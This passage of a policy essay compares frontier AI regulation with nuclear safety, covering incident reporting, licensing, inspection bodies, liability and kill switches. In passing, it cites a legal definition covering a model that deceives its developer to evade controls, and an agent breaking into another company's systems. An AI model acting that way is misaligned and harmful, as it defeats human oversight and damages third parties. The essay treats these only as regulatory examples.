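The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers must still comply with the Act, and signing the code is one way to show that they do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules in a single document, which suggests that a large company can manage to comply with both. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the Manchester Compact on 30 November and plans to seek support for it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

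The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company with the heavier duties, $3 million is about 0.6% of yearly revenue, so bad publicity may deter more than the fine does.

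AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three state laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws are mostly process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommended, and none requires developers to get a licence. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The pending FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas, including audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand.

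### What should count as an incident

Reporting rules work as an early warning only if they cover near misses. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical incident requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside any test meant to provoke it. A developer could argue that an agent breaking into another company's systems without hurting anyone was not a critical incident.

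Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests defining an incident by the developer's safety case instead of by harm. Before releasing a model, a developer would write down why it poses no serious threat to national security. Any event that weakened one of those claims would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur find security flaws, a single amateur using it to find one would count, whether or not an attack followed. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

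This would deal with the failure that preceded Three Mile Island, when the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the operators who needed it. But Ortega's scheme covers only models already released to the public, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face agents, which were still under test. He notes that it could extend to internal use. Developers would also have a reason to write vague claims that no event could weaken, so the agency would need the power to reject a badly written case.

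New York's new AI office will publish a summary of incident reports each year, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). This is better than leaving the reports unpublished, but AI developers may have much less time to learn from each other than the 18 months between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

### Licences, inspectors and lawsuits

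Licensing is the proposal closest to nuclear practice. Altman suggested a licensing agency for AI to the US Senate in 2023, and OpenAI now says it wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, so a developer would probably need one permit to train a model and another to release it, like the old construction permit and operating licence for a reactor. Deciding what the applicant should have to prove is harder. The Atomic Energy Commission could require fuel tubes to stay below 2,200°F, but an AI regulator has no equivalent figure. It would have to rely on expert judgment, as the Commission did in 1956, while competing with AI companies to hire the experts. Without clear tests, a licence could be expensive to obtain and still provide little evidence that a model is safe.

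In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, recommends starting with an AI version of INPO, the American nuclear industry's own inspection body, on whose advisory board he sits. He thinks such a body would be good at learning about new risks, which he separates from regulation's other job of punishing companies that break rules. AI companies won't want to lend their best engineers to inspect competitors, so he would give the body a permanent staff. It would begin with a few large companies working in the United States.

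The White House Accord has some of the same elements, but it lacks the most useful one, a single scale like the one INPO uses to grade all its members' plants. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed it and that each agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass after quite different examinations.

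Victor partly concedes a weakness in his proposal. He says that companies regulate themselves well when they fear that government will otherwise step in, but that the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. INPO's need for the NRC's help at Peach Bottom supports this worry. American utilities also lost little by sharing what they knew, because they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Peer review could still spread good practice among AI companies that want it, but it needs a regulator's backing to deal with a company that doesn't.

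Courts can act without prior agreement on how likely a disaster is. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules from nuclear power, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose that developers document their safety measures and be liable for the harm they cause. After an accident, these records would make it easier to show who had been careless.

Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would be worth the money for society but not for the developer. Nuclear law made this problem worse, because the 1957 act that gave reactor owners government cover also capped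 what they could owe.

Some people favor radical optionality, which means building up a government's ability to act and leaving heavy rules for later. A government might hire engineers, collect incident reports, secure the right to inspect models and rehearse an emergency shutdown. New York's governor, for example, is considering requiring kill switches that could isolate or turn off an out-of-control model, according to Infobae. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends that a government building advanced AI itself keep open the option of stopping if it can't build it safely.

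This is a good answer to the practical argument for waiting, because inspectors and incident reports are useful whatever the danger turns out to be. But a government can have all the information and powers it needs and still not use them, as Congress showed with steamboat boilers. It would help to decide in advance what evidence would lead to which rule.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

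*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies do much of AI's development. Software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

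Several of these objections apply to comparing AI with reactors as well as with weapons. A reactor serves one purpose, so its designers can list the accidents it must withstand. A developer may release the same AI model to chemists, schoolchildren and hospitals, who can use it for almost anything, so it is hard to write a safety case for "a stated use". The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, but once a developer lets people download a model, no one can recall all the copies, and safeguards such as Control Room no longer apply to them.

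Hatz replies that most of these works don't need the two technologies to be alike. Some use nuclear history for its vocabulary, some for warnings about what won't work, and some to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious controls. Finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. This is a fair defence of studying the comparison, but it doesn't justify copying a particular rule. A regulator couldn't apply Russell's limit of one in 10 million a year to AI without some way to calculate a model's risk as engineers calculate a reactor's. The case for requiring incident reports, or a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer, depends only on accepting that developers make mistakes and don't always notice them.
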